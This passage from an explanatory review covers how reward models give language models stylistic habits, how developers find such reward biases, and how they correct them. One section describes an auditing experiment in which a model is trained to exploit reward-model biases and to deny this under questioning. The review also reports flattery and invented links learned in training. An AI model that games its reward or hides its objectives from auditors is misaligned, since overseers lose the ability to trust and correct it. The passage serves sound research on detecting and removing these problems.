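Results for a related English phrase, "rather than", have been less consistent. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers on language technology used the phrase seven times as often in 2026 as in 2019. The researchers also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019. GPT-4o used the phrase 0.08 times per 1,000 words, slightly less than the original papers did. GPT-5.6 Sol used it 1.62 times and GPT-6 Sol 1.98 times, so the habit arose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6.

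People who compare answers seem to like the phrase "rather than". In two public collections of human comparisons, answers containing it had 37% and 24% higher odds of being chosen, after an adjustment for length. If the phrase itself caused the 24% increase, the formula for the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the phrase appearing by about 9 at β = 0.1. But answers with the phrase may also be better in other ways, so Zamaraeva and colleagues took sentences from real papers and replaced the "rather than" clause with one of the same length that made no contrast. Four reward models from one developer scored the original higher in 67 to 71% of cases. The replacement also changed what the sentence said, so the difference in content may explain some of this result.

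The researchers did not find the effect in a trained model. They tested Tülu 3, whose preference data slightly favoured "rather than", by having it write papers at three stages of its training. In papers based on sources from 2019, the phrase appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 words after supervised fine-tuning, 0.09 after direct preference optimisation and 0.04 at the end. With sources from 2026, the rate fell from 0.44 to 0.22 and then 0.21. Each figure comes from 13 or fewer papers that contained the phrase, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, training evidently does not always spread a phrase that a scorer favours.

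Suppressing one phrase does not remove the underlying habit. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers in response to a review, it used "rather than" less often but "X, not Y" more often. In the papers based on 2019 sources, "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77 uses per 1,000 words.

### Prose that is hard to read

Dense prose may have a different kind of cause, in which no scorer needs to like the style. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted constructions that earlier research had linked to slower or more difficult reading:

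- nouns turned into verbs, as in "calendar it"
- things as the subjects of verbs that normally need a person or animal, as when a function "swallows" an error
- three or more nouns in a row
- relative clauses without "that", as in "the job you hate"
- long distances between words that belong together grammatically
- pairs of words that rarely or never occur together elsewhere

The researchers collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine large recent models, along with some texts from five smaller ones. They compared these with similar human writing, such as film subtitles for the conversations and student essays for the essays. All nine large models used more of the unusual subjects and rare word pairs than people did. In conversation, most also used more stacked nouns, longer distances and more clauses without "that". Scriptwriters keep film dialogue short and plain, so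 it is a demanding standard for conversation.

In a second comparison, which avoids differences of subject, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back. This roughly preserves the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. The difficult constructions mostly became rarer. Translation would simplify almost any text to some degree, but text from the Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, changed much less than text from the large models. The researchers did not test how well people understood the texts.

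Clark and colleagues suggest that the cause is training on mathematics and code, which rewards a correct result whether or not the explanation is clear. Limited space for the model's working would then favour compressed language. They point out that the effects grow from Olmo's base version to its chat version to its reasoning version. But these are not successive stages of training, because the chat version of Olmo 3 starts from a fine-tuned checkpoint of the reasoning version, according to *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026).

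Researchers tested the effect of a length penalty on a model with 1.5 billion parameters as it learned, by reinforcement learning, to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Each event had a longer and a shorter correct wording, which usually differed by an optional word such as "that". Without a KL penalty, the model chose the shorter wording more than 98% of the time in both of the "that" constructions used in training, however small the length penalty. A KL penalty made the shift more gradual but did not prevent it.

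The preference carried over to phrases the model had not practised, such as "sure (that)", but to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only without the KL penalty. The experiment shows that a reward for short correct answers can change grammar that nobody scored. It does not show that commercial developers use such a reward, or that it produces stacked nouns and unusual verbs. Making models more capable also does not always make their prose denser. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and the gap was clear in eight.

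### Rival explanations

Each of these habits could have other causes, which predict different results.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model already has the habit at full strength |
| Human-written examples | The habit appears after supervised fine-tuning, at about its rate in the examples |
| Imitation of another model | It appears after fine-tuning on that model's answers, but not on other answers |
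| System prompt | It disappears when the prompt does |
| Chance during training | It appears in some repeats of the same training and not in others |
| Readers' attention | Complaints increase but counts do not |
| Reward | It grows during training on the reward, and does not grow if the reward no longer favours it |

Several causes can act together, as pretraining and reward may have done with the goblins. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) proposes a similar history for the em dash. Much of the web text used in pretraining contains markdown, a formatting system in which dashes mark list items and section breaks, and preference training might then have made dashes more common in ordinary prose. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 3.2 in a sample of human essays, and later training removed them. The finished GPT-4.1 used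 10.6. These figures don't show which later stage made the difference in either model.

Base models also have unusual styles, so an unusual style alone doesn't show that reward caused it. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models, including some base models, on 24 features, and every model differed from the baseline by more than 10% on at least 15 of them.

Imitation is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The "not X, but Y" construction became more common during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, in all five model families that Peng and colleagues studied. If some of the fine-tuning answers came from other models that had learned the construction from a reward, reward would be the original cause, but the model under study would have learned it by imitation.

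Researchers can test the effect of a system prompt directly with UltraFeedback, a public collection of model answers written under system prompts that included randomly chosen instructions. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% and of "rather than" by 15%, compared with an instruction to be helpful. The models date from 2023, and the effects are far too small to explain the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-6 Sol, which wrote their papers under the same prompts.

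Readers' attention can make a habit seem more common than it is. Wu and colleagues point out that users' complaints cannot show how common a habit is, because nobody knows how many answers gave no cause for complaint. Two experienced researchers judged 1,000 uses of "rather than" for Zamaraeva and colleagues. One found 91 annoying and the other 66, but they agreed on only 19. Two other readers treated the phrase as a sign of machine writing, although they could not tell passages by GPT models from passages written in 2019. The counts show that the phrase did become more common, but not every complaint has such support. People may still be complaining about em dashes after chatbots have stopped overusing them. In *AI Tells*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, Druck (2026) reports that the rate of em dashes in GPT-6 Astra's writing is 88% below the rate in human articles from before ChatGPT,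 but this figure still needs independent confirmation.

Comparing checkpoints from before and after each training stage would rule out several of these explanations, but it cannot show what within a stage caused a change. That takes a controlled experiment, which the goblin case also lacks. Peng and colleagues propose training copies of a model on the same preference pairs, with the construction left in for some copies and edited out for others. Developers would also have to repeat each run with several random seeds, because results can vary by chance. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the reward favoured neither of two wordings, yet runs with neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty ended up choosing the shorter one anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time.

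## How to find an unintended preference

OpenAI's audit of its rewards began with two words that people had already noticed. A developer who has not noticed any habit has to search more widely, which produces more false alarms.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing scored rollouts | Scored answers and a feature to look for | The feature's uplift | Other differences that explain the scores |
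| Rewriting answers | A feature and access to the reward | The effect of adding or removing the feature | Features nobody thought of |
| Automated proposals | Access to the reward and sample answers | A list of candidate features | Features that are rare in the sample |
| Analysis of comparison data | Pairs of chosen and rejected answers | Features that distinguish the two | Preferences that did not come from comparisons |
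| Audit of a finished model | The model, sometimes with its internals | Odd behaviour and clues to its cause | Which reward was responsible |

### Words, tone and average scores

A general measure of quality rarely reveals a habit of style. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark when Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched it for undesirable preferences in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026). They confirmed ten, in addition to the biases about length, hedging and agreement that Fein and colleagues measured in the same model. A benchmark score mostly reflects whether the reward model picks the answer with better content, and it can do that well while also scoring answers slightly higher for a particular phrasing.

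Averages also hide preferences that exist only for some prompts. Wang and colleagues found that the model favoured bold text but not lists across a broad mixture of prompts. It strongly favoured lists as well when the prompts asked for how-to guides.

A preference for a rare word is easy to find because a program can count the word without error. Suppose that "goblin" appears in 1 of every 1,000 answers from one model and 2 of every 1,000 from the next. In 100,000 answers from each, a text search would find about 100 and 200 that contain the word, a difference of almost six standard errors. The same program can count every other word too, so nobody has to guess in advance which word to look for.

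A habit of argument, such as rebutting a view that nobody holds, has no fixed wording, so the answers have to be read, at this scale usually by a language model. Suppose the model detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of all other answers. If the habit doubles from 1% to 2% of answers, the share of answers flagged rises only from 2.9% to 3.8%, and more than half of those flags are false alarms. If the newer chatbot's prose causes slightly more false alarms, the number of flags can rise even if the habit is no more common.

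### Comparing scores with and without a feature

The simplest method uses answers that the developer has already generated and scored. For each prompt that has answers both with and without the feature, the developer subtracts the average score without it from the average score with it. If two answers about the phone battery mention a gremlin and average 1.3 points, while the other six average 1.1, the difference, or uplift, for that prompt is 0.2. The developer then averages the uplifts within each dataset and counts how many datasets have a positive average.

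Suppose that 16 out of 21 datasets do, which is 76.2%. If the reward were indifferent to gremlins, each dataset would be equally likely to come out positive or negative, and the chance of 16 or more positive results would be about 0.013. OpenAI did not publish its number of datasets, but 21 is the smallest that gives its figure of 76.2%. (The calculation assumes that the datasets are independent, which may not hold if they contain similar prompts.)

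The figure of 0.013 applies only if the developer chose the word before looking at the scores. If a developer scanned 10,000 words that had no effect on the reward, about 130 would pass the test by chance. The same problem arises when testing one word on many rewards. If the word has no effect on any of 20 rewards, the chance that it passes on at least one is nearly one in four.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To limit the chance of any false alarm among 10,000 words to 5%, each word needs a p-value of 0.000005 or less. With 21 datasets, a word would pass only if all 21 results were positive. With 210 datasets, a word with 160 positive results would pass easily. The other remedy is to retest the words that passed the original threshold on new data. With 21 new datasets, only about two of the 130 false alarms would pass again.

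The method has little data on rare features. If 1 answer in 1,000 mentions a gremlin and the policy writes eight answers per prompt, only 0.8% of prompts will have answers both with and without a gremlin to compare. The method also cannot separate the effect of the gremlin from that of whatever tends to come with it, such as a livelier tone throughout the answer.

### Rewriting one feature at a time

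To find out whether a reward model favors the gremlin or the liveliness, a developer can take a finished answer, change only the gremlin and score it again. This is called counterfactual rewriting, and a language model usually does the editing. In the playful answer about the phone, it would delete "as if a gremlin were sitting on the fuel line" and leave the rest alone.

However, a language model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected spelling mistakes, whatever else they had asked it to change. They showed the effect using film reviews and a feature that should not matter to a reward model, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also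 fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

The solution, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, is to compare two rewrites. GPT-4o rewrites the review again so that it starts with a vowel, and the researchers calculate:

effect = r(second rewrite, feature restored) − r(first rewrite, feature removed)

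The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. Across the whole set, the double rewrite gave an effect close to zero however many typos the researchers added. The single rewrite and a plain comparison of average scores both showed a penalty for vowels that grew with the number of typos. On several real reward models, the plain comparison also gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did, so some reported length biases may partly reflect other qualities of long answers.

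The correction works only if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions. That is plausible for typos but less so for gremlins. The editor has to invent a joke to add a gremlin, and the joke may be good or bad. It only has to cut a clause to remove one, though it may substitute a different comparison. Rewriting twice would not cancel these differences.

Adding and removing a feature can also have different effects on the reward, so Reber and colleagues recommend estimating them separately. Removing gremlins from answers that have them shows how much the gremlins the policy already writes affect its reward. Adding them to other answers, including one about a will, shows whether the policy would get a higher reward by spreading them further.

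The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. But the developer still has to name the feature first.

### Letting a language model propose the features

Wang and colleagues used a language model to name possible biases. For each of 20 topics, they gave it several answers to the same prompt, with the reward model's scores, and asked which features were more common in the high-scoring answers. They tested the suggestions by rewriting answers to change each suggested feature, kept the most promising suggestions, asked for variations on them and repeated the process. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model preferred answers with it and Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judges, preferred answers without it.

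The researchers took both precautions against false alarms. After the Bonferroni correction and a manual check, 17 candidates remained, and ten of these held up on prompts that the researchers had not used in the search. They also used editing models from three companies, so that one model's habits would not determine the result.

The strangest candidate was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics, which probably no one would have put on a list of features to check. The search found it by accident, because one sampled answer contained a typo. Spelling mistakes and repeated words lowered the score, but extra spaces raised it by 0.91 points.

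Wang and colleagues tested what such a search misses by planting preferences in a reward model and recording how often the language model suggested them. It suggested a planted preference most reliably when many of the sampled answers had the preferred feature and many did not. A word found in 1 answer per 1,000 would usually be absent from the sample, so the language model would be unlikely to suggest it. The search also misses any preference that the reward model shares with the judge. If Claude also favored answers that mention goblins, that preference would not count as a bias.

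He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, went a step further and trained a language model to explain a reward model's choices. Given a prompt and two scored answers, the explainer lists features that might account for the higher score. The training had three steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote explanations for 4,825 pairs of answers, and the explainer learned to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposed features for 4,000 more pairs. An editing model added each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scored the results.
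3. Features passed if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it. Direct preference optimisation then trained the explainer to prefer features that passed to ones that did not.

For one prompt, "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed feature was answering directly before giving any context. Putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Removing the direct denial from the start of the stronger answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8.

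After training, between 38% and 48% of the proposed features passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o's explanations. A feature passes if the score moves in the right direction, however slightly. If an irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, a quarter of irrelevant features would pass in both directions. A single pass is weak evidence, and a feature needs to pass on many pairs before a developer relies on it.

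To look for biases, He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model. They kept features that passed both tests in cases where the reward model disagreed with human judges, then used GPT-5.5 to group these features into six mechanisms.

| Mechanism | How the answer changes |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | It says the same thing at greater length |
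| Polished prestige style | Formal or technical wording makes the same content seem more expert |
| Contextual mirroring | It repeats details that the user supplied |
| Scope broadening | It adds related topics that the user did not ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | It uses firmer wording, such as "should expect" for "can expect" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | It adds precise ranges or confidence levels |

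Several of these would be hard to find by counting words, because they depend on what the user asked and what else the answer contains. But 50 pairs contain only 100 answers, so a word like "gremlin" that appears in one of every 1,000 answers would have less than a 10% chance of appearing at all. The researchers also asked for features that apply generally, so the explainer might describe a preference for the word "goblin" as one for friendly or playful language, even if the reward favoured only the word.

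### Searching the comparison data

If a preference comes from labellers' choices, a developer can look for it in the comparisons before training a reward model. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this in three steps.

The researchers first convert both answers in a pair to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe each difference with a few features, typically about four, from a fixed set of 32. Next, a language model reads pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes that feature in words. A second model applies the description to other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results do not match the autoencoder's. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning,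 holding length constant.

On average, using these few features to predict which answer people chose gave about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. Preferences also differed widely among the seven datasets. Users of the comparison site Arena favoured answers with headings, lists and bold text by 19 percentage points and disfavoured refusals by 31 points. Reddit users favoured slang by 7 points, while raters in another dataset, PRISM, disliked an informal tone. A developer who mixes such datasets may not know which of these preferences the reward model will learn.

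The features describe correlations, and some are misleading. In the dataset Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain this. In the examples, sustainability seemed irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to mark down the topic where it is relevant.

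The method uses only 32 features per dataset, so it is suited to common differences. The rarest examples Movva and colleagues list occur in about 4% of pairs, so a rare word would probably not get its own feature. The method also can't measure preferences about features that never differ within a pair. For example, if labellers never saw a response that mentioned goblins, the data can't show whether they like such responses, but the reward model will still score them.

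In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an analysis predicts what a model will learn. They applied a sparse autoencoder to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed the chosen and rejected answers in Dolci, a public set of comparisons. They grouped related features into concepts and similar pairs of answers into clusters, then calculated how much more often each concept appeared in the chosen answers. If chosen answers are longer, they may show more of almost every concept, so the researchers compared each cluster with the rest of the data. They kept only results that had the same direction in two separate halves of the data.

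The researchers then trained the model on Dolci with direct preference optimisation and measured how its answers changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed. In a second analysis, which looked for effects confined to particular kinds of prompt, the predictions explained 58%. Many of these kinds of prompt each made up only about 0.1% of the data, so the model had few examples to learn each habit from.

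The analysis showed that some chosen answers in Dolci complied with unsafe requests, and the model did refuse fewer harmful requests after training. The analysis also pointed to flattery in answers about physics and to web links in answers on sensitive subjects. Most of the links were invented. The model's score on general sycophancy tests hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the flattery in physics answers.

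Bhalla and colleagues also deliberately trained a model to mention goblins. They rewrote answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts to include goblins and added comparisons that favored the goblin answer. The model then discussed goblins in about half of its answers to a standard set of test questions. But they used it to test ways of suppressing a habit they already knew about, so the experiment does not show whether their search would have found the habit on its own.

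Both methods need pairs of answers. If an AI judge scored answers against written instructions, as may have happened with the Nerdy reward, no human comparisons exist. A developer could instead pair the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and analyse the pairs.

### Auditing a finished model

An outside auditor may not have access to the reward or its data. In the 2025 experiment *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, four teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in reward models and hide that it did so. Anthropic later drew on the experiment's methods to audit its production models.

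In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed reward-model biases, such as a liking for film recommendations or for chocolate in recipes. Then they used direct preference optimisation to reward answers that exploited 47 of the biases. The model came to exploit the other five as well, so it had learned more than the specific behaviours it was rewarded for. Finally, they trained it not to admit any of this when questioned.

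Auditing failed when it relied only on the model's answers. Another language model questioned the audited model in 100 conversations, adapting its approach as it went, but almost never got a confession, even when the questioner already knew the secret. The researchers also asked the audited model to write the user's side of a conversation, or to continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. These two techniques had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, in the original experiment, but they revealed almost nothing in the replication.

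Access to the model's internals gave a better clue. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that another company had trained on the ordinary Llama model to examine the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's replies. One feature was active where the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding needless decimal places, and also in the invented documents about reward models.

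But the researchers already knew what they were looking for. In the ordinary Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor might have dismissed it. No teams took part in the replication, so it is unclear whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

The model hid the reason for its habits, but the habits were still visible. It exploited the biases about as often after the last stage of training as before, and anyone could have counted oddities such as the film recommendations by comparing its answers with those of the ordinary Llama model. Questioning a model about an ordinary style tic is less promising. Before its training in concealment, this model could explain its habits because the invented documents had described them. A chatbot that picked up a habit of mentioning goblins from a reward has usually not been trained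 on such an explanation, so it may be unable to explain the habit.

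## How to remove the preference or limit its effect

A developer who finds an unwanted preference can drop the whole reward signal that contains it, as OpenAI did with the Nerdy reward, but this also gives up the playfulness OpenAI wanted. Other remedies try to keep the useful part of the signal by changing the reward, the optimisation, the training prompts, the data or the finished model.

### Correcting the reward model

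The linear correction that Fein and colleagues tested removes one direction from h, the list of numbers that represents an answer inside the reward model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change the weights of the last layer instead. The score is w · h plus a constant, where w is the list of weights. To correct for an attribute such as length, they compute

w_new = w − λ · ( (w · C) / (C · C) ) · C

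Here C is the direction in which h tends to move as the attribute increases, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Removing a direction from w changes the score exactly as removing it from h does. The method is new in how it chooses C, λ and the attributes to correct.

The method covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. A small neural network learns to measure each one inside the reward model, using simple counts and, for most attributes, pairs of answers in which one is a rewrite with more or less of the attribute. The method then tries several values of λ and keeps the one that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than 2 percentage points. For a new set of answers, it corrects up to four attributes that strongly influence the scores there. This does not require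 labels showing which answers people preferred.

After the correction, average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with the original and corrected versions of one reward model. Its answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original version, and 285 after training with the corrected one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers from the corrected run slightly higher (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). For a small Llama model, answer quality was the same with both versions.

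The correction takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the reward model. However, someone has to specify the attributes beforehand, and the current seven don't include creature metaphors. A developer could add them using a word count and some rewritten answers.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used 500 examples to find neurons in a reward model whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. They then held these neurons at their median values whenever the model scored an answer, so the neurons no longer responded to differences between answers.

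The researchers fixed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters. GRM then picked the best and worst of several answers to each of 60,000 prompts. The best answer was longer than the worst in 51.7% of pairs, down from 54.9%, and had more exclamation marks in 61.9%, down from 67.6%. In the larger FsfairX, they fixed only 0.085% of the neurons, and the preference for length did not change. The method did little harm but also had little effect. A Gemma model trained on the corrected GRM's choices wrote answers less than 2% shorter than one trained on the original GRM's choices.

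### Why a correction can reverse a bias or move it

Suppose a reward model gives correctness a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5. Setting λ = 1 in the formula above reduces the weight on length to 0. Setting λ = 1.5 reduces it to −0.25, so the reward model favours short answers.

One of the methods Shinoda and colleagues used for comparison estimates how much of FsfairX's score comes from length and subtracts it. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on questions where the better answer is plainer than the worse one, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on those where the better answer is more elaborate. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the correction mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another.

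Many tests of bias cannot detect such a reversal. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. Some of the large gain on that test could therefore come from over-correction. The 2-point limit on lost accuracy guards against this, and the training result is evidence against it, since Qwen3-4B's answers did not become shorter than they were at the start.

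A correction can also strengthen a different habit. Another of Shinoda and colleagues' comparison methods subtracts 0.001 points per character. With this penalty, GRM's best answer was the longer one in only 25.7% of pairs. The Gemma model trained on these choices wrote shorter answers than it had before this training, but it used 0.66 exclamation marks per answer, compared with 0.50 after training with the uncorrected GRM. One possible reason is that short answers contain more exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". If answers with an exclamation mark were 200 characters shorter than otherwise equal answers, the penalty would give them a 0.2-point advantage. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply their odds by exp(2), or about 7.

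Removing the bonus for one habit can also make another more common, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers mention a goblin, 0.1% mention a raccoon and none mention both. If mentioning either creature adds 0.5 points to the reward and β is 0.1, training would raise goblin mentions to 57% of answers and raccoon mentions to 5.7%. If the developer removes only the goblin bonus, goblin mentions stay below 1%, but raccoon mentions rise to 12.9%.

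### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. Nobody needs to know what those mistakes are. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large "gold" reward model takes the place of human judges. They trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and in some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among labellers.

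An ensemble of reward models can combine its scores by taking the average, the average minus a multiple of the variance, or the lowest score. Suppose one of five models scores answers that mention a gremlin 0.5 points higher, and the mention makes no difference to the other four models' scores. The average then rises by 0.1, the average minus half the variance rises by 0.08, and the lowest score doesn't change. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of a gremlin by 2.7, 2.2 and 1 respectively. If it were trained on the biased model alone, it would multiply them by 148. But if all five models share the bias, the combined score rises by the full 0.5 under all three methods.

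In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the reward models' scores still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy, but the two cautious methods showed none. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which considerably reduced the final gold score.

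Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and made several reward models from each. Ensembles of reward models did better when their members came from separately pretrained models than when they shared one. In one test of best-of-n selection for summaries, the selected summary beat an ordinary one 90.0% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model.

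Even the more varied ensembles of reward models produce habits of style. In data on helpful answers, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list format. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's answers contained lists, whether it was trained with the whole ensemble or with any one of three of its members. In a summarization task, training with the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models' scores differ in useful ways on answers like those in their training data, but that the models can all make the same error on answers very different from those.

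Later theory supports this explanation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a larger ensemble approaches the policy that is ideal for its members' average reward. That policy is good if the members' errors cancel out, but it has any bias they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors.

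Ensembles also take a lot of compute, because every rollout needs several scores. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), they are still the most common way to estimate how uncertain a reward is, but some methods now need less compute. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one reward model to estimate its own uncertainty about each answer, and GRPO then gives uncertain answers less weight. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores and uses it to derive an adjusted reward for ordinary KL-penalised training.

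None of these methods is likely to stop a habit that is consistently rewarded. If labellers slightly prefer answers that mention gremlins, or an AI judge treats goblins as a sign of playfulness, reward models trained on the same judgements will all give such answers higher scores. A single model that estimates its own uncertainty may also report low uncertainty for those scores.

### Limiting the optimisation

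A stronger KL penalty limits all the changes that training makes, both wanted and unwanted. Suppose that before training, 30% of a model's explanations are clear and 0.1% mention a gremlin. Being clear adds 1 point to an explanation's score, and mentioning a gremlin adds 0.5. By the odds formula, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a clear explanation by exp(1/β) and the odds of a gremlin mention by exp(0.5/β).

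| Penalty β | Clear explanations | Answers with a gremlin |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 0.27% |
| 0.25 | 95.9% | 0.73% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 12.9% |

Doubling β halves both changes in log-odds. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.25 seems worthwhile here, because nearly all explanations stay clear while gremlins become much rarer. Raising it further to 1 loses almost half of the clear explanations and prevents few additional gremlins. Raising β would also reduce a useful habit exactly as much as the gremlin if that habit started equally rare and earned the same bonus.

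Early stopping involves the same trade-off, since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like ending training early. Developers also need a measurement to decide when to stop, and overall quality is a poor one because it can keep rising while a tic spreads. Counting "gremlin" at every checkpoint would reveal the problem earlier, but only a developer who already suspected the word would know to count it.

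Bounded reward shaping passes the score through a function that levels off, such as 1/(1 + exp(−r)), so raising an already high score adds little reward. Under this function, a gremlin that raises an average answer's score from 0 to 0.5 adds only 0.12 to the reward, and one that raises an excellent answer's score from 3 to 3.5 adds 0.02. At β = 0.1, the odds of a gremlin would grow by a factor of 3.4 among average answers and 1.2 among excellent ones, compared with 148 without shaping.

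Bounding the reward mainly protects against extreme scores, but a small bonus for style can affect training without them. Where bounding shrinks that bonus, it also shrinks the reward for clarity. With GRPO, bounding may not weaken the bonus, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can cancel the reduction.

A penalty aimed at the habit avoids some of these problems. *IR³* (2026) splits an estimated reward into a legitimate part and a part that depends on exploitable features. The developer can subtract the exploitable part, or set a ceiling on its average and adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the average is above the ceiling and lowering it when the average is below. For goblins, the ceiling could be based on how often the model mentioned them before training. This approach does not penalize clarity, but the developer must know which feature to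 limit, and a strong penalty could also remove goblins from fairy tales.

### Asking for the habit during training

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for the unwanted habit to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

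In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the method reduced unwanted behaviour in four kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Instructions generally worked better if they drew out more of the behaviour before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where the initial model responded to them. But the method can be sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model against sycophancy much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

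Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This could happen because, in fine-tuning, the push to make a word more likely is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the word. If "gremlin" has a probability of 0.001, the push is 0.999. An instruction that raises the probability to 0.3 reduces the push to 0.7, and raising it to 0.9 reduces the push to 0.1. This would also explain why stronger instructions tend to protect better.

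*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by training Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers. Inoculation lowered the model's average loss on those answers from 3.70 to 3.36 nats per token, while neutral instructions did not. After training, a judge rated the model's malice at 31.6 out of 100 with inoculation and 91.7 without.

They also tested preventative steering, which adds a direction for the trait to the model's internal activations during training and removes it afterwards. It protected the model about as well as inoculation, with a rating of 33.3, even though it raised the loss to 3.97, so a lower loss cannot explain why both methods work. Steering also reversed the training signal along the direction for malice, while inoculation only brought it close to zero. Inoculation still worked when they removed that part of the signal, and there is no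 complete explanation yet.

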